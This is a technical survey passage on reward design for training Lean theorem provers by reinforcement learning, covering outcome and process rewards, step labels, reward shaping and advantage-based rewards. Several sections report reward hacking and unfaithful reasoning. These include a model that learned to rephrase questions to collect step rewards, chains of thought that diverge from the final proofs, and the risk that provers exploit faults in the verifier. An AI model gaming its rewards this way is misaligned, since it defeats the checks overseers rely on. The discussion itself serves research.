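To show the model how to correct failed proofs, Ji and colleagues collected some and had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correct them using Lean's messages. They kept the corrections that Lean accepted and trained the model on about 7,000 examples, some showing a correction and others a proof that worked the first time.

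In the reinforcement learning stage, training skips the tokens of Lean's messages. The model reads these messages but did not write them, so there is no reason to change how likely it is to produce them. The reward for the model's own text depends on success or failure, plus a smaller amount for following the required format. Lean's message may identify the exact tactic that failed, but the model receives this only as information for its next attempt, with no separate reward for that tactic. Ji and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward based on Lean's feedback, without good results.

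The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and rewards but without Lean's messages. The table gives MiniF2F scores with 32 attempts per problem.

| Starting model, 7 billion parameters | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With Lean's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill | 63.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

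For the Kimina model, the benefit seems to come from revising proofs rather than from writing better ones the first time. Its first proofs scored 64.7%, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning. One revision raised the score to 68.4%, and three raised it to 69.2%. Revision also did better than trying more often, since the original Kimina model reached 67.2% with 128 attempts.

The DeepSeek model gained much less. Its score rose by one point on MiniF2F and fell from 49.0% to 47.8% on another benchmark, ProverBench. Ji and colleagues think this model had already gained most of what it could from such training. They also had fewer useful problems for it, because it solved many of the candidates either every time or never.

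### The reasoning that Lean does not check

| Prover | What the model writes | What Lean checks | When the reward comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and NanoProof | One tactic at a time | Every tactic | After a complete proof |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Leanabell-Prover | A proof with reasoning in its comments | The proof without the comments | After the whole proof |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | A long chain of thought, then a proof | The final proof | After the whole proof |
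| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | A chain of thought, a proof and possibly a revision | Each proof the model submits | After the attempt |

AlphaProof and NanoProof write tactics, and Lean runs all of them. The other provers also write explanations in ordinary language, which Lean does not check. These explanations may make up most of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's output, nearly nine tenths if its proofs are about as long with reasoning as without.

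Training still changes how the model writes its chain of thought. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's reasoning and its answer as a single action followed by a single reward. In theorem proving, the answer is the formal proof. If Lean accepts the proof, GRPO makes both the proof and the chain of thought before it more likely, whether or not the reasoning was sound. For the chain of thought, the accept signal is therefore outcome supervision, like checking only the final number in a word problem.

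As a result, sound reasoning can go unrewarded. In the example about the sum of the roots, the accepted and rejected versions contain the same correct comments. Training would reinforce those comments in the accepted version and discourage them in the rejected one because of an unrelated tactic.

Bad reasoning can also come before a good proof. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to show that sin 2x = 7/25, given that sin(π/4 − x) = 3/5. The informal solution correctly finds that cos x − sin x = 3√2/5. It then uses this difference as if it gave the product of sin x and cos x, and concludes that sin 2x = 6/5, which is impossible because a sine cannot be greater than 1. The next line simply states that sin 2x = 7/25.

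The Lean proof below this solution is valid. A correct argument would square the difference, which gives 1 − sin 2x = 18/25 and then the answer. This step uses the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1, which the informal solution omits. The Lean proof supplies the identity to `nlinarith`, an automated tactic that can multiply known facts together, and the tactic completes the proof. The informal solution was part of the model's input here, but a model that wrote the same solution itself, followed by the same proof, would get the full reward.

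A model whose chain of thought looks like an honest record of how it found its proof may have learned that style from text written with hindsight. To teach Leanabell-Prover to check its own work, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude to write reflections on failed proofs. They gave Claude the error message and a correct proof, but told it not to mention either and to write as though it were checking a proof of its own. Ren and colleagues describe a similar practice behind Kimina-Prover, whose developers started with finished proofs and had language models write the reasoning afterwards.

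During reinforcement learning, Leanabell-Prover's scores rose, but the habit of self-checking that Zhang and colleagues had tried to teach it grew weaker. They take this as a sign that such habits are hard to build into a weak model. The reward could also explain the decline, since it gives credit for an accepted proof and nothing extra for useful self-checking, but they did not test that explanation.

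Ren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs frequently departed from the plans in its chain of thought, but they did not report a rate. Ding and colleagues estimated how often flawed reasoning lies behind correct final answers, but we can't assume their estimate applies to proofs. A wrong argument can reach the right number by chance more easily than it can produce a proof that Lean will accept, though automated tactics make such a proof easier to reach. Departing from the plan is also not always a mistake, since a model may find a better proof while writing it.

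Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward early in reinforcement learning to keep proofs closer to their plans. It penalises the model if any lemma proposed in the chain of thought is missing from the `have` statements in the final proof. In the example about squares, the chain of thought proposes `h₁` and `h₂`. The model could ignore them and prove the theorem with the single tactic `positivity`, which handles simple goals of this kind. Lean would accept that proof, but the consistency reward would penalise the model for it. Ren and colleagues say that the reward made proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems, but they don't give scores with and without it.

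The consistency reward checks the structure of the plan, not the explanation around it. A false reason for `h₁` in the chain of thought would not change the reward as long as `h₁` appeared in the proof. A model could also earn the reward by stating and proving both lemmas, then finishing with `positivity` without using them.

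## Whether the verdict is an outcome reward or a process reward

The accept signal works as outcome supervision for the chain of thought, because Lean never checks that text. The formal proof is harder to classify, because the kernel checks every inference in it but the model in training receives only one bit for the whole proof.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, defines the two kinds of reward with formulas. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier judges the result correct and 0 otherwise, while a process reward is a sum with one term for each step. A proof assistant's accept signal has exactly the first form. But the book also describes outcome rewards as evaluating the final answer and process rewards as scoring intermediate steps, and in a formal proof the verifier checks the intermediate steps. The formulas and the description lead to different classifications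 here because "process supervision" combines three properties that usually occur together.

### Inspection, detail and standard

It helps to test a reward separately for inspection, detail and standard. Inspection is whether the grader examines every step or only the end result. Detail is whether the learner receives a judgement on each step or a single judgement on the whole attempt. Standard is whether formal validity is enough to make a step good, or whether people must also understand the step and approve of it.

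| Feedback | What the grader inspects | What the learner receives | Standard for a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer | One bit | None |
| One label per solution from a large process reward model | Every step | One bit | A model's imitation of human judgement |
| Human step labels | Every step up to the first mistake | One label per step | A person's judgement |
| Accept signal | Every inference | One bit | The rules of the logic |

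In the early comparisons on word problems, answer-key grading checked only the final answer, while human labelers judged each step of the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues also tested a single label per solution, based on whether its reasoning was sound. Its performance fell between the other two, which suggests that checking the reasoning and labeling each step both helped.

The accept signal depends on every step of the proof, so no proof that relies on 7 × 8 = 54 can earn the reward. But the verdict doesn't identify which step failed, since a rejected proof scores 0 whether the mistake is in the first tactic or the last.

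The result on the third test depends on which standard one uses. OpenAI argued for process supervision partly because it encourages a model to follow "a human-approved process". The kernel checks steps against formal rules instead, so it can accept a step that people find obscure and reject one they find obvious if the proof leaves out the reason. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that provers now write proofs of thousands of lines that pass Lean's check but are hard for people to understand.

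Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *LeanPRM* on how often the two standards disagree. They wanted step labels for training models that check proofs written in ordinary language. A language model wrote each proof as a list of sentences, each paired with a piece of Lean code, without seeing Lean's output. If the Lean proof compiled, every step was labeled correct. Otherwise, the first failing step and every step after it were labeled incorrect. A second model reviewed each failure and tried once to repair it if the only problem was syntax.

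To check the labels, the team had Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs with the labels hidden. It found a mistake in one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and no mistake in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

Many of the rejected steps were mathematically sound but written incorrectly in Lean. When the Lean failed because it rewrote an equation in the wrong direction, Claude judged the step as stated in words to be sound in 28 of 30 cases. When the model had used an automated tactic on a goal the tactic could not prove, as in the earlier example with `linarith` and complex numbers, Claude judged 23 of 30 steps sound. Even among steps classed as unjustified assumptions, it found 13 of 30 sound. The team removed proofs whose first failure was in the formalization, which made up about 35% of the incorrect proofs.

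In this sample, acceptance by the proof assistant was good evidence that a careful reader would find the steps sound, but rejection was much weaker evidence that the reader would object. But the judge was a model rather than a mathematician, and a reader can find a step sound without understanding why anyone would take it.

The choice of standard may also affect what a model learns from the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of a small model to check proofs, one on their Lean-based labels and one on OpenAI's human labels. The copy trained on Lean-based labels did better on four of five benchmarks but worse on ProcessBench, where it scored 74.9 and the other scored 83.0. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, and the Lean-based labels can be stricter. That could explain part of the gap, but the training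 sets also contain different kinds of problems.

### The verdict as a product

A formula makes the relation between the verdict and the steps precise. For a proof with n steps, let vᵢ be 1 if step i is valid and 0 if it is not. Let c be 1 if the steps together prove the stated theorem completely, and 0 otherwise. Then:

```
accept = c · v₁ · v₂ · … · vₙ
```

If any factor is zero, the whole product is zero. The formula needs c because a proof can consist entirely of valid steps and still be incomplete. If a model leaves out the last line of `swap_and`, the three remaining tactics are valid, but p is unproved, so c is 0. Replacing that line with `sorry` has the same effect. Kim and Yun similarly distinguish the soundness of a tactic from the completeness of a proof.

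If Lean accepts the proof, the product of the step labels is 1, so every label is 1. Labels that record only validity therefore add no information to the verdict on an accepted proof. Kim and Yun accordingly give every tactic in such a proof the same score. In word problems, by contrast, a correct final answer does not determine the step labels, as in the pens solution.

If Lean rejects the proof, at least one factor is 0, but the verdict alone does not show which. Step labels show where the proof failed, or that every step was valid but the proof was incomplete.

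The product can also be written as a sum, which fits the definition of a process reward. The sum starts at 1, and 1 is subtracted at the first invalid step, or at the end if all the steps are valid but the theorem remains unproved. For a ten-step proof with its first error at step 4, the terms are three zeros, a −1 and six more zeros. The total is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the product. Whether this is process supervision depends on what the training program does with the terms. The learner gets feedback on a step if the program attaches the −1 to step 4. If the program adds up the terms first and passes on only the total, the learner gets the same accept signal as before.

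### What the place of failure is worth

If a rejected proof has ten steps and its first error is equally likely to be at any of them, the error's position provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can distinguish eight possibilities and four can distinguish sixteen, so distinguishing ten takes slightly more than three bits.

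If every step after the first error also counts as wrong, the ten labels can form only ten patterns, one for each position of the first error, so they contain no more information than that position does. The position provides less information when errors cluster. If half of all first errors occur at step 3 and the rest spread evenly over the other nine steps, the position is worth about 2.6 bits.

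Counting later steps as wrong can also hide a correct step. In the failed version of `swap_and` that uses `exact h.left` twice, only the first use is wrong, and Lean can check the two halves separately. Kim and Yun's rule counts both uses as failures. They reason that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after an error builds on an invalid beginning.

The average amount the labels add depends on how often the model succeeds. The table assumes ten-step proofs with first errors spread evenly over the steps, and it leaves out proofs that are merely incomplete.

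| Share of attempts accepted | Information in the verdict | Average extra information in the position |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 2.49 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 3.29 bits |

On a hard problem the verdict is nearly always 0, so it carries very little information, while almost every attempt has a first error to locate. GRPO makes this worse because it learns only from differences in reward within a group. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the probability that all G attempts in a group receive the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, that probability is about 10% at a success rate of 25% and about 92% at a success rate of 1%. When all eight attempts fail, the accept signal gives the model no direction in which to improve, even if the proofs failed at eight different steps. These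 figures measure how much information the labels would provide, not whether it would help the model find a proof.

The overseer learns nothing new from the labels, because anyone who has the proof and a copy of Lean can check the proof and see where it fails, whether or not the training program used that information. Human step labels do add information, because no program could derive them from the solutions. Lean's labels are a by-product of a check that the training program runs anyway.

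This weakens one possible safety argument for rewarding individual tactics, which is that it helps people see where a formal proof goes wrong. They can see that equally well when the prover is trained on the accept signal alone. Rewarding tactics could still change which proofs the prover learns to write.

### Whole proofs, tactics and lemmas

In reinforcement learning, a learner takes actions in a sequence of states, and whoever sets up the training decides what counts as an action. Depending on that choice, the same verdict can be feedback on a step or on a result.

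If the whole proof is one action, there are no intermediate steps to reward, so there is no distinction between process and outcome rewards. Kim and Yun instead treat each tactic as an action, with the proof so far as the state. The accept signal then comes after the last of several actions, which makes it an outcome reward, and an error in one tactic can serve as a label for that step.

*Rethinking Supervision Granularity* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes single tactics and whole proofs as opposite extremes in preparing examples for supervised training. It proposes learning from segments of proofs, which are between the two in size.

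Even when the action is a tactic, how detailed the feedback can be depends partly on how many tactics the model uses. A rejected four-tactic proof of `swap_and` has four possible places for the first error, so the error's position provides at most 2 bits of information. If a model tries to prove a theorem with one call to `tauto` and fails, the position provides no information, because there was only one step.

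Lemmas show most clearly that whether a verdict is an outcome or a process reward depends on how the task is described. In the earlier outline of `squares_nonneg`, a prover can treat each lemma, such as 0 ≤ a², as a separate task with its own accept signal. That signal is an outcome reward for the task of proving 0 ≤ a², but a step label for the larger theorem, because it shows whether one part of the proof is finished. The factors in the product then fall into three groups, one for the steps that prove the first lemma, one for the steps that prove the second, and one for the step that combines them.

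Training on lemmas, as Ren and colleagues did, can help where whole proofs fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* starts from the problem that the success rate of whole-proof generation falls exponentially with proof length.

The product formula shows how this can happen. Suppose each step of a proof is valid with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A ten-step proof then succeeds about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step proof only 0.6%. A model that restarts from the beginning after each failure needs about 169 attempts on average to finish the longer proof, or nearly 17,000 steps. If the proof divides into ten lemmas of ten steps, and the model can keep each lemma it proves, it needs on average about 1.7 attempts per lemma, or about 167 steps in total.

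The saving is so large because the example assumes that someone has already found the right ten lemmas. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, object that most earlier work gave the prover lemmas written by people, which does not test its ability to plan. They withhold the directly relevant lemmas at test time and use reinforcement learning to encourage the model to propose its own. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* also reports success in training models to break proofs down. Its approach gets past plateaus in ordinary training because working with lemmas leads the model to explore more varied proofs, and each new lemma can become another training problem.

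A verdict on a lemma shows only that the lemma is proved. While working on `squares_nonneg`, a model could propose and prove 0 ≤ a⁴, and Lean would accept the lemma even though it would contribute nothing to the theorem. Used as a step label, the verdict therefore measures only whether the step is valid, like the kernel's check of a single inference.

### How researchers classify the signal

Zhang and colleagues call Lean's verdict an outcome reward, as opposed to a stepwise reward, because their model receives it only after Lean has compiled the whole proof. They also say that a proof assistant can validate each reasoning step. These claims are consistent because Lean can check every step and still give the model a single verdict on the whole proof.

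Kim and Yun call Lean a "symbolic process oracle", a phrase that describes the proof assistant and everything it can report, not just its one-bit verdict on the whole proof. In their formulas, that verdict is the outcome reward and the scores for individual tactics are the process reward. They agree with Zhang and colleagues about how to classify the verdict, but differ about how much of Lean's feedback to use in training.

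The tactic scores pass the tests of inspection and detail, and they use formal validity as the standard, but they depend on the outcome. A tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, while a tactic before the first error in a rejected proof gets a separate value used only for that case. The same `intro h` can therefore receive different scores depending on what the model writes after it.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, give the name "process reward" to something much closer to the accept signal. Their model solves logic problems in ordinary language. Alongside each step, it writes a structured record containing the conclusion, the rule it used and the premises it relied on, and a formal prover checks these records. The reward for an answer is:

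- 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes;
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails;
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the right format;
- 0 in other cases.

This reward passes the test of inspection, at least for the reasoning that the records cover. In one example, the model correctly answers whether Hattie gains her community's respect, though its argument is faulty. Grading against an answer key would give full marks, but this reward is low. The reward fails the test of detail, because an answer with one bad step among ten gets the same 0.3 as an answer with ten bad steps. Chen and colleagues use "process" for what the grader checks, and Zhang and colleagues use "outcome" for what the learner receives.

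Agrawal and colleagues discuss a case that is even closer to the product formula. Some training methods combine a process reward model's scores for the steps of a solution into one number, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Agrawal and colleagues call this treating a process reward model as if it were an outcome reward model. They classify the combined score by how detailed it is, since combining the scores discards the information about individual steps.

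The product and the minimum of the step scores are always the same when the labels are exactly 0 or 1, but they can differ widely when the scores are learned. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95 and a product of about 0.60, so a long correct solution can look doubtful merely because each step scores slightly below 1. Agrawal and colleagues found many correct solutions with low products on harder sets of problems. They also found that a model trained on such combined scores can raise them without getting more answers right.

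A process reward model predicts whether a step is correct rather than checking it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that such a model is a learned judge that needs labelled steps for training, and that the model it grades can learn to exploit it. A check based on fixed rules needs no labelled steps. Lean's step labels come from this kind of check, so Kim and Yun can give detailed feedback without training another model.

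### Process-based systems

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give a more demanding definition of process in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay for the AI research organisation Ought. In their definition, a process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end, according to its final results. Most systems fall between the two.

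Under the process-based approach, evaluators judge a piece of work without looking at results by asking whether it is "structurally the right thing to do". Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had not watched similar telescopes succeed, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

A formal proof fits this description fairly well. People can trust the theorem because every step follows from earlier ones, even if the prover that wrote the proof usually fails. The prover itself does not fit, because training makes it more likely to write whatever Lean accepted before, and nobody has to decide that a particular tactic was the right thing to try. Stuhlmüller and Byun discuss a similar case in MuZero, a game-playing program from the same family as AlphaZero. One of its networks looks like a model of how the game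 works, but training adjusts all the networks together to earn more reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way people could interpret.

Provers that learn from lemmas fall between outcome-based and process-based systems. Ought describes intermediate systems in which each component has a clear role but learns from outcomes. A lemma gives the prover a clear task, and the prover learns from whether Lean accepts its proof. For the system to count as process-based, the division into lemmas would also have to make sense to people, which Lean does not check.

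Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process for two main reasons. The first is that outcomes are hard or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades. This matters little in formal mathematics, where a verdict on a proof is easy to get. The second is that capable systems will eventually learn to game measures of their results. The accept signal is still such a measure, and systems have some room to game it by exploiting faults in the program around the kernel.

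One objection to process supervision is that every visible step is also an outcome. Before a model writes a step, it performs computation that nobody inspects, so a list of good steps may reveal little about how the model produced them. Labeling every tactic in a prover would likewise only supervise the results of that computation in smaller pieces. Stuhlmüller and Byun partly address the objection because they aim to limit both the computation that people cannot inspect and the intermediate information that people cannot interpret.

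Another objection to human approval is that people who judge each step in advance may reject good steps because they don't see the point of them. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators found strange, and it turned out to be strong. A supervisor who approved only familiar moves would have rejected it. A proof assistant accepts any valid tactic, familiar or not, so a prover can earn the full reward for a proof whose steps no mathematician would have chosen or can easily explain.

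## Why a valid step need not deserve credit

A tactic can obey every rule of the logic and still ruin a proof. Validity means that a step follows the rules, while progress means that it makes a finished proof more likely. Lean checks only validity. In the earlier proof that every natural number has a larger one, the first tactic offered n + 1 as the larger number. Here a prover offers 0 instead:

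```lean
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n < m := by
  refine ⟨0, ?_⟩
  sorry
```

Lean runs `refine` and leaves the goal `n < 0`, with no error and only the usual warning about `sorry`. But no natural number is less than 0, so the tactic has turned a provable goal into an unprovable one.

The tactic is valid because a proof of n < 0 would prove the theorem, with 0 as the larger number. When a tactic is valid, proofs of the new goals give a proof of the old one, but the new goals may have no proofs. Some tactics never turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. `constructor`, for example, splits "q and p" into q and p, which are both provable if the conjunction is. The risk comes from tactics that commit to a choice, such as naming a number or deciding which half of "p or q" to prove.

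A valid tactic can also fail to advance the proof. Kim and Yun show their model failing on a 2019 IMO problem about functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, which failed because it cannot reason about an unknown function. Their scoring rule marked `omega` as the error and treated the substitutions as sound. They acknowledge that the substitutions were unproductive and that their rule does not capture this.

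### Value and advantage in a proof search

Reinforcement learning has standard measures of progress. A prover's policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks each tactic. The value of a goal, V, is the probability that the prover will finish the proof from there if it follows its policy. The Q-function, Q, gives that probability after the prover applies a particular tactic. The tactic's advantage, Q − V, is how much it changes the prover's chance of success.

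The table shows this for an imaginary prover trying to prove `exists_larger`. The prover chooses a number in the first three rows and tries to finish the proof in the others.

| Goal and its value | Tactic | How often the prover picks it | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃ m, n < m (0.60) | `refine ⟨n + 1, ?_⟩` | 50% | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| ∃ m, n < m (0.60) | `refine ⟨2 * n + 1, ?_⟩` | 30% | 0.50 | −0.10 |
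| ∃ m, n < m (0.60) | `refine ⟨0, ?_⟩` | 20% | 0 | −0.60 |
| n < n + 1 (0.90) | `exact Nat.lt_add_one n` | 90% | 1 | +0.10 |
| n < n + 1 (0.90) | a tactic that raises an error | 10% | 0 | −0.90 |
| n < 2 * n + 1 (0.50) | `omega` | 50% | 1 | +0.50 |
| n < 2 * n + 1 (0.50) | `exact Nat.lt_add_one n` | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |

The starting value is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60. All three opening tactics are valid, but two have negative advantages. Offering 0 leaves a goal that can't be proved. Offering 2n + 1 leaves a provable goal, but this prover often tries to close it with the wrong fact.

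The advantage therefore depends on the prover as well as the tactic. If the prover learned to use `omega` every time it reached n < 2n + 1, that goal's value would rise to 1 and the starting value to 0.75. The advantage of offering 2n + 1 would then be +0.25, although the step was already valid before the prover improved.

The step advantages add up to 0.40 along any accepted proof and −0.60 along any failed attempt. Offering n + 1 and finishing gives 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and offering 2n + 1 and finishing gives −0.10 + 0.50 = 0.40. Each total is the accept signal minus the starting value, which is roughly GRPO's advantage for a whole proof before scaling. Step advantages divide that total among the tactics.

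Checking a tactic in Lean does not measure these advantages. A training program can estimate a goal's value by running the prover from it many times and counting the accepted proofs, but this takes much more computation than checking one tactic. Kim and Yun propose a simpler model in which the value, or chance of success, is the product of the chances that each remaining step runs without error. In this model, the value never falls until the first error. But all three opening tactics in the table run without error, so the model would assign the same value after each, although the actual values are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.

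### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, applied this idea to mathematics problems written in ordinary language. They argue that a step's reward should measure progress towards a correct answer, even if the step is trivial or repetitive, because a model may need such steps to find it.

A search that can keep only two partial solutions illustrates the difference between Q, the chance of success after a step, and advantage, the change in that chance. One partial solution has a 60% chance of success and the other a 30% chance. The possible next steps change the 60% to 55%, 50% or 70%, and the 30% to 50%, 35% or 25%. Choosing by Q keeps the steps to 70% and 55%, although the latter lowered the chance of success from 60%. It discards the step from 30% to 50%, which made the most progress.

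To measure progress, Setlur and colleagues use a second model that completes the solution from before and after each step. They call it a prover, although it does not write formal proofs. The choice of this completing model matters:

- If it is the same as the model in training, the rewards add nothing new. Training on outcomes already adjusts each step, on average, according to how it changes the model's own chance of success.
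- If it is very weak, it fails from almost everywhere, so every step seems to make no progress.
- If it is very strong, it succeeds from almost everywhere, and again the steps look alike.

A useful completing model lies between these extremes and can be weaker than the model in training. When Setlur and colleagues used the Q-function of a strong completing model as the reward, the trained model only rephrased the question. A strong model is just as likely to succeed after a rephrasing, so every rephrasing earned a high reward.

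Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict progress, using Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They report that test-time search was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient than with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards made training about six times as sample-efficient. Previous automatic step rewards had gained only 1% to 2%. But in the search comparison, the progress verifier guided the search step by step while the outcome model ranked finished solutions, so the gain doesn't come from the choice of reward alone.

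A strong model completing a proof in ordinary prose can notice a bad step, say so and start again, but in a Lean proof, once `refine ⟨0, ?_⟩` has left the goal n < 0, nothing the model writes next can prove it. A perfect prover would have a value of 1 at every provable goal and 0 at every unprovable one. Its advantage would be 0 for each tactic that kept the goal provable and −1 for a tactic that made it unprovable. The advantage would therefore identify ruinous tactics exactly, but would not distinguish a direct route from a detour.

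### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Any reward for intermediate steps creates a risk that the prover will collect it instead of finishing proofs. Potential-based reward shaping is a way of adding rewards that avoids this in principle. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds a reward for each move from one state to the next:

```
extra reward = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)
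```

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (γ = 1), every potential between the start and the end cancels out, so the extra rewards for an attempt add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start).

If every finished attempt has a potential of 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(start), whatever the prover did. Suppose each goal's potential is its value in the table. Offering n + 1 earns 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30, and finishing the proof earns 0 − 0.90 = −0.90, for a total of −0.60. Offering 0 has the same total, because it earns −0.60 at once and nothing afterwards. Since shaping changes every attempt's total reward by the same amount, the best policies stay the best. Adding the accept signal to the final step of the successful proof gives 1 − 0.90 = +0.10, which is that step's advantage. Advantages are therefore the accept signal reshaped with value as the potential.

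Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999. They also proved a qualified converse, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If a bonus on moves between states must preserve the best policies in every environment, it has to take this form, apart from rescaling the rewards. The potential doesn't have to be accurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), it can even change during training, which is useful when it comes from a model that is still learning.

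If a prover earned 1 for an accepted proof and 0.1 for every tactic that runs without error, a two-tactic proof would earn 1.2, but proving 0 = 0 thirteen times without finishing the proof would earn 1.3. Setting the potential to 0 when an attempt ends would take back the 1.3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses without this structure can favour longer attempts or delay their end.

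Time limits can break the condition too. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an attempt may stop after 324 moves with some potential left over. Discounting shrinks this remainder to less than 4% of the largest potential. Without discounting, the remainder would not shrink, so a program training a prover would also have to set the potential to 0 when an attempt runs out of time or space.

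Reward shaping that preserves the best policy can still change the course of learning, so a prover may reach a good policy faster or more slowly than it would with the accept signal alone.

Under GRPO, shaping rewards have no effect if the training program adds them into one score per proof. Every attempt at a theorem starts from the same goal and so receives the same extra amount, which GRPO subtracts with the group average. Shaping can help only if each tactic receives its own reward. *TACO* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, writes its step reward as a difference of potentials but applies it to whole attempts and normalises it within groups. It therefore presents the shaping theorem as support for its design, not as a guarantee for the full training method.

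Kim and Yun also interpret their tactic scores as shaping. They start with a potential of 0 at the end of an attempt and work backwards, choosing each earlier potential to match the scores. This is possible for any list of scores, but it gives the starting goal a different potential in each attempt. The theorem requires one potential per state, because otherwise the total reward added by shaping would differ between attempts. They do not claim that their method preserves the best policy.

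### Recovering step rewards from totals

If advantages only divide up the final result, a learner might work out the division from results alone. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied this mathematically. In their setting, an attempt has H steps, each step has a hidden reward, and the result is the sum of those rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the sum. The learner learns only from a fixed collection of past attempts.

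Their method looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each state and action so that the rewards add up to the observed totals. It then gives these estimated rewards to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in judging a new policy π is at most a constant times:

```
H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / N )
```

N is the number of past attempts, and |R| is the number of candidate reward rules, one of which must be correct. C is the state-action coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did. If π relies on actions the old policy rarely took, C is large and the learner needs more data.

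A similar coefficient for whole attempts can be far larger. Suppose a task has one state at each of ten steps, the old policy chose between two actions at random, and π always chooses the first. Each ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so C is 2. But the old policy made π's sequence of choices only once in 1,024 attempts, so the ratio for the whole sequence is 1,024. Jia and colleagues showed that the smaller coefficient is enough for outcome supervision, which was commonly expected to depend on the larger one.

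Their proof has to rule out errors that cancel. An estimated rule might give too much reward early in an attempt and too little later, so that every total still looks right. But when different beginnings lead to the same state and can have the same continuations, a single continuation cannot cancel early errors that differ from one beginning to another.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H, but those factors can be large. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies their bound by about 32, and the learner would need 1,000 times as many attempts to bring it back down. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that with additive rewards, learning from totals unavoidably takes about H times as many attempts as the best known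 lower limit for learning from step rewards.

The reward also has to be a sum over the chosen states and actions. Ren and Xie consider a reward that is the product of step successes, as in the formula for the accept signal, and prove that the learner may need exponentially many attempts. The problem is like opening a combination lock by trial and error. With 20 two-way choices, a random attempt opens the lock about once in a million tries, and a failure gives almost no information about which choices were wrong. Under their bound, the learner needs at least 262,144 attempts before the expected shortfall can drop below one eighth. With labels on the individual choices, the learner would find the combination quickly.

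*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide for learners that make their own new attempts. Outcomes are almost as informative as step rewards if a limited range of experience can cover everything the policies might do. But the paper also constructs two-step problems in which learning from step rewards takes a moderate number of attempts, while the number needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward rule.

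Jia and colleagues also show that the advantage function of any policy is a sound process reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest total advantage is also the best policy for the original task. This result bears directly on progress rewards. It holds because of the cancellation shown in the table, which leaves total advantage different from the original reward only by the starting value, which no choice can change.

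The Q-function has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which maximising it produces a policy that scores at least 1/3 lower than the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, a prover that offered n + 1 and then added two harmless tactics before finishing would receive 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 1 = 3.70, compared with 1.90 for finishing directly. With advantages as the reward, the harmless tactics add nothing and both proofs total 0.40. The proof still succeeds under the Q-function, but the Q-function rewards delay, as it did when Setlur and colleagues' model learned to rephrase the question. Sound advantages are not always useful, though, since those of a very weak completing model are also sound but nearly all zero.

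### What counts as a state in a proof

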